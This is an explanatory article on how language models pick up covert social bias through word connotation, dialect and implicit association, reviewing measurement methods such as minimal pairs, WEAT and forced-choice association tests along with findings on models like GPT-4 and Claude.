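# Subtle Biases in Language Models from Word Choice, Dialect and Implicit Association

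## How language models learn social judgements from text

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise records, sort job applications and answer medical questions. Developers train the models on enormous quantities of human writing. Through the same process, a model learns the facts and grammar in that writing, the attitudes of the people who wrote it, and the words they use when they doubt somebody. As a result, a model can treat people differently because of a turn of phrase or a way of speaking, even when nobody has mentioned race, sex or class. This bias can be present even though the same model gives answers that reject prejudice when a user asks about it directly.

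### Predicting the next word

For any opening, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

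The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which developers have it predict each next word in a vast body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives about 2.53. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the penalty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in this way on more than 15 trillion tokens.

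The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the text. This target does not distinguish facts from attitudes. A model can learn some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2". Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can also learn to expect professors to be men from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

### How a prediction becomes a judgement

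Suppose a model receives one of two short texts about a customer in a dispute. The first is "The man reports that he paid the bill. He is probably", and the second replaces "reports" with "insists". The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

| Next word | After "reports" | After "insists" |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| honest | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| mistaken | 0.10 | 0.19 |
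| lying | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| all other words | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The two words that favour the man have a combined probability of 0.42 after "reports" and 0.25 after "insists". The combined probability of the two that count against him rises from 0.14 to 0.33. A common way to get a decision from a language model is to compare the probabilities of two candidate words and take the higher, as Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with "positive" and "negative". Comparing "right" and "mistaken" this way gives opposite judgements of the man for the two verbs.

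A language model can learn to distrust people who "insist" without being given a rule to do so. Writers tend to use "insists" when someone disputes the claim, and a contradiction often follows within a line or two. They use "reports" when they simply pass a claim on. A model that matches these frequencies will rate a man who "insists" differently from one who "reports". Many other English words carry associations like these. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, discuss "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral when asked. However, "cause" often appears near words for damage, chaos and illness, and "restore" near words for peace and health.

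Language models learn social stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved snapshots of open models from different points in training. They measured which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model's general command of language was also improving fast. Models also leaned further towards a stereotype when the stereotyped pairing of words was more common in the training text. This correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from the 2,000th training step onwards in both of the models they checked for it.

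This correlation doesn't prove that the word pairings produced the preferences, but it is what we would expect if they did. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, about 3% as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Whose text, and whose ratings

If a model reproduces the patterns in its training text, it matters who wrote that text. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that the archive is far from a random sample of what people write. It over-represents wikis, news sites and blogs, is heavily skewed towards English, and comes mostly from an active minority of users.

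Developers then filter the training text. One popular kind of filter discards pages to which a small model trained on Wikipedia assigns low probability, which unintentionally leaves mainly Standard American English (SAE) in a neutral, semi-formal tone. African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, makes up very little of the data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports estimates as low as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Some of the text that resembles AAE wasn't written by its speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites "Mock Ebonics", online parodies of AAE, as a drastic example of online text in which a way of speaking is paired with contempt for the speaker.

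A pretrained model only continues text, which may not answer a question helpfully, so developers train it further. They first show it instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use human feedback training to adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Usually, a rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Many of the datasets are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers estimate the scores from the raters' choices and train the language model to produce responses that would score well.

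There can be few raters. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University built one such dataset with 28 annotators. Raters can spot a slur in a single response, but they can notice a tendency to doubt people who "insist" only by comparing the responses to two nearly identical prompts, which isn't part of the standard task. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, human feedback improved what models said about African Americans without clearly changing how they judged speakers of AAE.

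### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias is a difference in how a model treats people when the input names their group. Covert bias is a difference that cues such as dialect or wording trigger when the input names no group. Both terms classify bias by what is in the input, without assuming that the model has a mind. Psychologists draw a related distinction about people's minds. Apsel and Jones explain that explicit bias consists of attitudes a person consciously holds about a group, while implicit bias consists of automatic associations that indirect tests reveal.

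Overt and covert bias need to be measured separately because one is a poor guide to the other. Hofmann and colleagues found covert judgements much harsher than overt ones, whereas Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. Leaving a person's race out of the prompt does little to reduce bias, as Kalluri notes in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024). A first name or a grammatical habit can act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without naming the group.

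Unstated judgements can enter a language model through association, connotation or dialect. Association occurs when a group and a trait appear together so often in text that the model links them, even though it does not state the link when asked. Connotation is the evaluation or attitude that a word such as "insists" carries beyond the fact it reports. Dialect has an effect when the grammar and spelling of a message shift the model's estimate of the writer's character or worth.

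Researchers distinguish representational harm, in which a system depicts people in a negative, stereotyped or demeaning way because of their identity, from allocational harm, in which a system distributes opportunities, resources or services inequitably. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to Barocas and colleagues in 2017 and gives an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women as an example of representational harm. If a model summarises a customer's complaint in a way that makes him sound like a liar, the harm is in how it portrays him. If the company then refuses him a refund because of the summary, he also loses money.

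*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observes that representational harm often leads to allocational harm. A degrading portrayal can also do damage without influencing any decision. Older discussions treated language systems mainly as a source of representational harm, since few organisations used them to allocate resources or opportunities. That is much less true now that employers and hospitals use them in making decisions.

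### The minimal pair

To test whether a cue changes a model's output, researchers build a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in that cue, such as the "reports" and "insists" texts. The idea comes from experiments on people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) describes an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names.

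The minimal-pair design supports a causal claim because the experimenter sets the cue. In ordinary data, people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics, so a gap in how a model rates them might come from the topics. In a minimal pair, both versions have the same topic. The effect for that pair is the model's output on the treatment version minus its output on the control version. The output could be, for example, the probability the model assigns to "honest" after each version. Averaging over many pairs gives the typical effect. Language models suit this design better than people do because a researcher can run the same model on each version separately, without the first affecting its response to the second. A recruiter who has read one version of a résumé may remember it when judging the other.

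Comparing a model's answers to a pair of texts measures the effect of the edit between them, and that edit rarely changes only the trait being studied. Any edit alters surface wording along with meaning, and surface wording can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions about patients. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they reworded a sentence but kept the gender the same. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

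Yang and colleagues control for the effect of rewording itself by giving each input a second, harmless edit that changes about as many tokens, then checking whether the edit of interest moves the output further. Measuring probabilities as well as final answers can reveal effects that the answers alone would miss. For example, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real effect that leaves the answer unchanged. Direction also helps distinguish a bias, which shifts answers one way, from the more or less random effects of rewording. When Yang and colleagues applied their method to a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, they still found a clear gender effect that was small but consistent, so the extra comparison does not eliminate every finding.

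### Three meanings of "bias"

A good minimal pair shows that a cue changes the output. It doesn't show whether that change is bias, partly because people use the word in three ways and switch between them.

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any statistical regularity that a system has picked up, or, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it, "bias is the regularities discovered". They found that in word representations built from web text, the names of flowers sit closer to pleasant words and the names of insects closer to unpleasant ones, as in psychological tests on people. This association is a bias in that sense, though it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly. The researchers reserve the word "prejudice" for regularities that do harm, and they argue that no algorithm can identify these unaided, because doing so takes knowledge of the society in question.

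Statisticians more often use "bias" to mean systematic error, where an output misses the truth in a consistent direction. A model can fit its training text perfectly and still make this kind of error, because people don't write about things in proportion to how common they are. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the example that people mention heads more often than kidneys.

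The international standard cited in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". In everyday speech bias usually means unfair treatment, but some differences that fit this definition are proper, so a claim of unfairness needs a separate argument. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) mention a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green cards, which is a mistake caused by treating everyone alike. They recommend that anyone who claims a system is biased should say which standard of equal treatment it breaks and why breaking it is bad in that setting.

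An accurate association can still lead to unfair treatment. The word representations that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues studied reflect the real share of women in various occupations, so a model that associates nurses with women has learned a true statistic. But a hospital that let this association lower a male applicant's ranking would be treating him unfairly. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) covers such cases because its definition of bias includes the gap between the world as it is and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination.

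The man with the disputed bill could be an example of any of the three. The link between "insists" and doubt is a regularity of English, which anyone can check by counting how often they occur together. It produces a systematic error if customers whom clerks describe as insisting have paid just as often as other customers. Checking this requires payment records. The link becomes unfair if, for instance, clerks write "insists" more readily about customers from one group, because the model then judges those customers less credible based on the clerk's choice of verb.

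## Implicit association: links between groups and traits that a model does not state

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when researchers had it write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management, it tended to give management to Ben. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report both results in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. This link between men and management, which the model rejects when asked directly, is an implicit association.

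### Reaction times in people

Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to find links that people don't report on questionnaires. Participants sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In the race version, they first use one key for White faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. Later the pairings switch, so that White faces share a key with unpleasant words. Some participants get the pairings in the opposite order, in case practice or tiredness affects the result. People are typically slower when the pairing goes against the stereotype. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) gives the usual explanation that people respond faster to whatever comes to mind more easily. The score, called D, reflects the difference in reaction time between the two pairings.

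Reaction times depend on caution as well as association. *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, by LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues, reanalysed data from 115,601 people on 39 topics. It used a race model, in which evidence builds up for each key and the person presses the key whose evidence reaches a threshold first. The speed of the build-up reflects how easy the decision is, which is what D should capture. The height of the threshold reflects caution, or how sure the person wants to be before answering. Caution explained a significant part of the variation in D that ease did not. People tend to be especially cautious on the counter-stereotypical pairings, which makes them look more biased than they are, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* (2026).

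LaFollette and colleagues consider the IAT a crude instrument, though they don't think their result invalidates it. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) is harsher, arguing that a procedure can give consistent scores without measuring what its designers claim, and that the IAT is a particularly clear example. Project Implicit, the nonprofit that offers the test online, warns against using it for diagnosis, but organisations still use it in diversity training and even in discussions about hiring.

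### Distances between words

The first well-known version of the test for machines replaced reaction times with distances between words. It comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the final version of the study of flowers and insects, which *Science* published in 2017. The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space, here with 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie near each other. Researchers measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin, which is 1 if the words lie in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

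The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could be men's names, Y women's names, A career words and B family words. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic S is the average of s over X minus the average of s over Y. The effect size d is S divided by the standard deviation of s across all target words.

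Suppose four words have invented positions in two dimensions, with "office" at (1, 0), "home" at (0, 1), "John" at (0.8, 0.6) and "Amy" at (0.6, 0.8). John's cosine is 0.8 with "office" and 0.6 with "home", so s(John) = 0.2. Amy's cosines are the reverse, so s(Amy) = −0.2. The statistic S is therefore 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, and the positive sign means that the man's name is closer to "office".

Four words are enough to compute S but not a meaningful effect size. With one name on each side, the standard deviation is always half the gap between the names, so d equals 2, its maximum, however small the gap. Suppose we add "Greg" and "Lisa", each exactly as close to "office" as to "home", so each has an s of 0. Then S falls to 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.14, and d is 1.4.

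To check whether a result could be chance, researchers regroup the target words at random and count how often S is at least as large. Our four names can be split into two groups of two in six ways, and two of the six give an S of 0.2, so the toy result could easily be chance. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 possible groupings.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on web text, and reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had found in people. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were. Ordinary text therefore contains enough information to recover these associations.

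The size of the effects is less certain. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. It is also unclear whether the associations are implicit. Openly and subtly prejudiced sentences in the training text both affect the embeddings, so *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) describes the WEAT score as a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias. Embeddings also can't answer questions, so there is no stated view to compare the associations with.

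### A test for closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't let outsiders see their models' internal representations. Even when researchers can see them, the representations may not match what a model writes after training on human feedback. Bai and colleagues therefore designed two tests that need only the model's answers.

GPT-4 appeared nearly unbiased on existing benchmarks. When asked ambiguous questions about who had done something wrong or failed at something, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Across 70 decision scenarios that stated the person's race, it answered yes in 89% of cases for White people and 91% for Black people.

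In their Word Association Test, the prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, and tells it to write one label after each word. The labels might be "Julia" and "Ben", and the words a mixture about home and work. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype completely, 0 means it showed no overall tendency, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 labeled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy", using each label seven times. Five of the seven "girl" subjects were humanities or arts and five of the seven "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, the labels were "black" and "white". GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score of 1.

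The Relative Decision Test checks whether a model follows stereotypes when it makes decisions about people. The model first writes short profiles of two people from different groups, then assigns each person one of two roles or topics. In one scenario, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". In another, it matches two job candidates to a higher-status and a lower-status job. The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalized group, so 0.5 is neutral. Bai and colleagues kept the scenarios subtle because a blunt question would prompt the answers that models learn to give about prejudice.

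They ran both tests on eight models, all trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four smaller open models based on Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes, with nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability. The main run used 33,600 prompts and took place in the spring of 2024, so all eight models are now well behind the leading ones.

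On average the models followed the stereotypes in both tests. According to the supplement by Bai and colleagues, the mean score was 0.24 for word association and 0.65 for decisions. These are some of the averages across models:

| Stereotype | Word association (neutral = 0) | Decision (neutral = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark" and "light" skin, good and bad words | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| "Black" and "white", good and bad words | 0.71 | 0.64 |
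| Disability, good and bad words | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Age, good and bad words | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender, science and humanities | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| African American names; hiring | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Asian names; hiring | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sexual orientation, good and bad words | −0.12 | 0.43 |

The paper counts 19 of the 21 stereotypes as showing bias in each test. The supplement's more conservative counts for the main run are 15 for word association and 16 for decisions. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.41 and GPT-4 0.39, compared with 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Model size made no clear difference to the decisions.

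The very high scores for skin tone and for "black" and "white" may partly reflect the colour words themselves, because English uses "dark" and "black" for bad things that have nothing to do with race, as in "dark times" or "a black mood". The scores near zero for African American names fit this explanation. The gender results don't have this problem, because the career test used names such as Julia and Ben. GPT-4 scored 0.76 on that test.

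### From association to decision

Psychologists have long argued about whether IAT scores predict how people behave, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that findings are mixed for both people and language models. To test this in GPT-4, they put the two tests in one prompt, so that each word list came with a decision. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a discriminatory decision change with the association score. The coefficient was 0.986 (95% confidence interval 0.753 to 1.219), so the odds are multiplied by about 2.68 (e to the power 0.986) when the score rises by one point, for instance from no association to a complete one. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

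That link is sizeable, but it is hard to interpret because a single prompt covered both tasks. When GPT-4 made each decision, its input already included the word list it had completed. A list that puts Ben next to "office" and "salary" could push the model towards giving Ben the management workshop. Bai and colleagues also point out that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which limits what we can conclude from the result about realistic tasks.

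When the tests are separate, average association scores and average decision scores are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1) across the 21 stereotypes in the main run. In the table's hiring rows, for example, African American names had almost no association with bad words, yet 72% of the hiring decisions went against Black candidates. The comparison isn't exact because the hiring prompts in this run indicated race through a candidate's accent instead of a name. The models also refused about a fifth of the decision tasks, most often those about guilt and weapons, which could distort the averages. Still, anyone who used the association scores to decide which kinds of discrimination to worry about would have missed some of the largest.

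There is some newer evidence in favour of prediction. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found that stronger associations significantly predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. (In their data, step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, whereas Apsel and Jones found a selective reduction.)

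Only part of the dispute about the human test applies to models. A researcher can make a model's score more reliable by giving it thousands of fresh prompts, which removes most of the random error that affects a single person's score. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, as Replication Index says of psychological tests. Researchers can also have a model make the decision that matters many times, changing only the group, so an association score is most useful for suggesting which decisions to test.

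### Relative choices and forced choices

Bai and colleagues chose relative decisions because psychologists had found that implicit bias is clearer when people compare two candidates than when they assess each one alone. They tested this with GPT-4 by having it write only one profile and answer yes or no to a single assignment. Bias fell but did not disappear. For example, GPT-4 approved of science for female students 91% of the time and of humanities 100% of the time.

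Asking a model to compare two people reveals more than asking about each separately, because it can't answer favorably about both. A model with a slight preference for Ben can still answer that he and Julia would each lead a good management workshop, but the preference decides the answer when the model must choose one of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback training may add to the effect, since raters usually provide that feedback by choosing between two responses.

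Separate assessments did reveal one asymmetry between groups, mainly in unfavourable assignments. GPT-4 answered yes to these at a rate of 0.59 for people from non-marginalized groups and 0.85 for people from marginalized ones. For favourable assignments, the rates were 0.93 and 0.97.

Forced-choice prompts may create the bias they are meant to measure. Few people would say that "agony" belongs with either of two surnames, but the instruction in the Word Association Test does not allow the answer "neither", so a model with no real association still has to choose one.

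Bai and colleagues shuffled the words and randomized the order of the labels, so the choices of a model with no tendency in either direction should cancel out over many runs. For example, with African American names and one wording of the prompt, GPT-4's mean score over 50 runs was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.22. The interval could be that wide only if most single runs scored close to 1 or −1. GPT-4 was evidently sorting the good words to one name and the bad words to the other, but which name got the bad words varied from run to run.

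The format therefore creates the neat division of each list into good and bad, but it doesn't by itself make the division go the same way each time. A single striking list, such as the one with eight negative words for "black", is weak evidence on its own, but GPT-4 did the same thing in nearly every run, which is strong evidence. A high average shows how consistently a model leans one way when it must choose, but the lean itself could be slight.

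A model that sees "black", "white" and a list of good and bad words may recognise a stereotype test and complete the familiar pattern. The shuffling doesn't rule this out, because the familiar pattern always links the same group with the bad words. The low-key decision scenarios are less open to this objection, and they also give results closer to neutral for the race stereotypes that score highest on word association.

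The forced choice matters more for some uses than others. An employer who asks a model to pick one of two finalists imposes the same constraint as the test, while an employer who asks it to check each application against fixed requirements is closer to the yes-or-no version, where bias was weaker.

### Counting reasoning tokens

A word list shows what a model produces but not how it got there. Lee and Lai looked for a measure closer to a reaction time in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). They counted the tokens in the intermediate text that reasoning models write before giving an answer.

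Each prompt listed the names and words for a test, then gave a rule. The stereotypical rule might be "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and the counter-stereotypical rule swapped the two. The model then had to categorize one word, such as "Steve". Both rules make the right answer obvious, so any difference in length should come from how well the rule fits what the model has learned. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, based on Caliskan and colleagues' tests, with 20 wordings of the question and 12,920 queries per model.

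The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens under the stereotypical rule, then under the counter-stereotypical rule. For flowers and insects, the "stereotype" is that flowers are pleasant.

| Model | Flowers and insects | Race (first of three tests) | Gender and career |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64, 126 | 330, 522 | 70, 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 196, 259 | 222, 230 | 177, 209 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 106, 194 | 140, 149 | 94, 108 |
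| Qwen-3 8B | 238, 441 | 295, 317 | 175, 181 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 232, 253 | 386, 339 | 280, 213 |

Four of the five models used significantly more tokens when the task went against the stereotype in all three gender tests and in at least two of the three race tests. OpenAI's o3-mini had an average increase of 53% across tests. The other increases were often small, such as about 4% for DeepSeek-R1 in the race test shown here.

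Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved like the other models in the tests on flowers, musical instruments and age, but in every race and gender test it used more tokens to follow the stereotypical rule than the counter-stereotypical one. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause. Claude discussed bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. It also often identified the task as an IAT, but it mentioned the IAT nearly three times as often under the counter-stereotypical rule, where it used fewer tokens, so identifying the test doesn't explain the reversal.

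Claude refused 21% of the queries, and 84% of those refusals came under the stereotypical rule. The o3-mini model refused fewer queries, and 85% of its refusals came under the counter-stereotypical rule. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because refusals tend to be long.

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the extra tokens. The paper reports that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to go over the problem excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. If "Steve" suggests "career" and the rule assigns the name to "family", we would expect the model to write more.

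Caution could also lengthen the text, much as it slows people down in the IAT, and the token counts for o3-mini suggest that it does. In the race test above, o3-mini used 330 tokens even when the rule matched the stereotype, nearly five times as many as in the corresponding gender condition. Something about race made it write more under both rules. If caution adds more tokens under one rule than the other, the difference between the rules will reflect caution as well as association.

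Other researchers object to treating this text as thought. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the habit confuses people about how models work and leads to questionable research. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected performance. This criticism affects Lee and Lai's main result less than it might seem, because the result depends on the length of the text, which is a fact about the model's behaviour whether or not the words explain the answer. Calling that length "effort" is an interpretation, and Lee and Lai acknowledge limits to the comparison with people. IAT participants have to hurry, whereas the models could write as much as they needed.

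### Attitude or statistical link

None of these tests can establish that a model has a hidden opinion, though the term "implicit bias" may suggest one. Word embeddings are fixed lists of numbers, yet they show the same pattern as people who take the IAT, so the pattern alone can't be evidence of an attitude. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that associations are measured indirectly, and they say the term does not imply anything about conscious or unconscious states. Lee and Lai write of "implicit bias-like patterns" for similar reasons.

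One reply is that the contrast between attitudes and associations is too sharp, since human implicit bias may also consist of associations. Some philosophers argue that implicit bias is not merely associative and unreflective, because certain interventions change the behaviour it causes, which they could not do if it were. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can and Can't Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments*, finds problems with that argument and concludes that implicit bias seems to be associative, though not necessarily unreflective. If Byrd is right, a model and a person could share the part of implicit bias that the tests measure, even if the person also has feelings and the model has none.

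An attitude is normally more than one association. Someone who dislikes a group tends to show it in several ways, such as in what they assume about its members, whom they hire and what they find hard to accept. The associations in language models look more fragmented. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models that treated African American names neutrally in the word lists still steered Black candidates towards lower-status jobs. In Lee and Lai's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the usual pattern for race and gender but not for age. We would expect this if models learned many separate associations from different kinds of text and later training altered them unevenly. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave on another.

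## Connotation: judgements carried by the choice of words

Tests of implicit association look for judgements about groups, but a word can also carry a judgement regardless of whom it describes. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both mean that someone spends little, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. Spending little is their shared denotation, or literal meaning, and the praise or criticism is the connotation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a well-known example on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." The difference is often slighter. "Declined" and "refused" both mean that someone said no to an offer, but "refused" sounds more hostile.

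Connotation differs from sentiment, which is how positive or negative a whole text is. "Her mother died on Tuesday" has negative sentiment, although every word in it is plain. Connotation also differs from a stereotype, which is a belief about a group, such as the belief that old people are stingy. "Stingy" would be an insult even if nobody believed that, though stereotypes can affect who gets called stingy. A sentence can also imply things that no single word in it carries. "He paid some of the bills" suggests that he left others unpaid. The writer can cancel that suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them", but it is much harder to call someone stingy and then cancel the criticism.

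### What a verb implies

A single verb can carry judgements about several people at once. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) records these judgements in a connotation frame, which lists what a verb suggests about the agent, who acts, and the theme, the person or thing acted on. The frame has nine entries, each positive, negative or neutral. Three record the writer's attitude towards the agent, the writer's attitude towards the theme, and the attitude between agent and theme. The other six record whether the event is good or bad for each of them, whether each is valuable, and how each feels afterwards.

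Their main example is "violate". Here is its frame applied to the sentence "The landlord violated the tenant's privacy":

| Entry in the frame | Polarity | What a reader takes from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Writer towards agent | negative | The landlord is at fault |
| Writer towards theme | positive | The writer sides with the tenant |
| Between agent and theme | negative | The tenant resents the landlord |
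| Effect on theme | negative | The tenant has suffered harm |
| Value of theme | positive | The privacy was worth protecting |
| Mental state of theme | negative | The tenant is upset |

The frame's remaining entries concern the landlord's own gain, worth and mood, about which the sentence suggests little. Strictly, the verb's theme is the privacy, which can't be upset, so a reader attributes the resentment and distress to the tenant. The frame can't do this because it describes a verb out of context. "The landlord entered the tenant's flat without notice" could describe the same event. From that sentence, readers learn what the landlord did and can decide for themselves who is at fault.

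Rashkin and colleagues collected 15 judgements for each of 1,000 common verbs. The annotators seldom gave opposite answers, but they often disagreed about whether a verb was neutral or slightly loaded. Their average agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so connotation depends partly on the reader. The researchers then used word embeddings to predict the frames of verbs outside their training set, and got about 68% of the entries right. The embeddings came from patterns of word use alone, so ordinary text contains a good deal of information about which verbs convey blame or sympathy.

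Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) added two more entries, power and agency, in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. Power describes which of the two participants has authority over the other. A man who "implored" a tribunal to show mercy is beneath it, while a man who "demanded" mercy seems to be above it. Agency describes whether the agent is decisive and drives events, so a princess who "waited" for her prince has little. The 772 film scripts they studied used high-agency verbs disproportionately for men. When the narration's use of such verbs for a character rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the character was a woman fell by about 61%.

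The same contrast appears in research on job references. References often describe men in agentic terms (leading, achieving, acting independently) and women in communal ones (helping, being kind, getting on with people). Both kinds of word are complimentary, so a test for insults or negative sentiment would miss the difference.

### Loaded wording in what models write

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT described a student called Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her university and a student called Joseph as a "natural leader". For their main test, they gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, biographies that differed only in name and gender, and asked for reference letters. They then used a classifier to label each sentence agentic or communal.

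Both models wrote a significantly larger share of agentic sentences for men. ChatGPT, working from one biography, called the woman "great to work with" and the man "a standout in the industry". The gap also appeared in details the models made up, and in women's letters these details were even less agentic than the letter as a whole. One weakness is that Wan and colleagues trained their classifier on examples from ChatGPT, so its labels partly reflect how ChatGPT portrays agency.

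Models may have exaggerated a gender bias already present in human writing. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared professor reviews and reference letters written by people with those written by models, and found considerably larger gender gaps in agency in the models' texts.

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) did not find this gap in a more recent study, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. They gave ChatGPT-5.0 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for orthopaedic surgery training, with the applicant called Hannah in one prompt and Eric in the other. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words 0.86% and 0.88%. Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. But the researchers compared 30 measures, not counting two that checked for gendered words, and one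 or two of those would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. None of the three differences reappeared when they called every applicant Alex and changed only the pronouns, though a new difference appeared in "prosocial" words.

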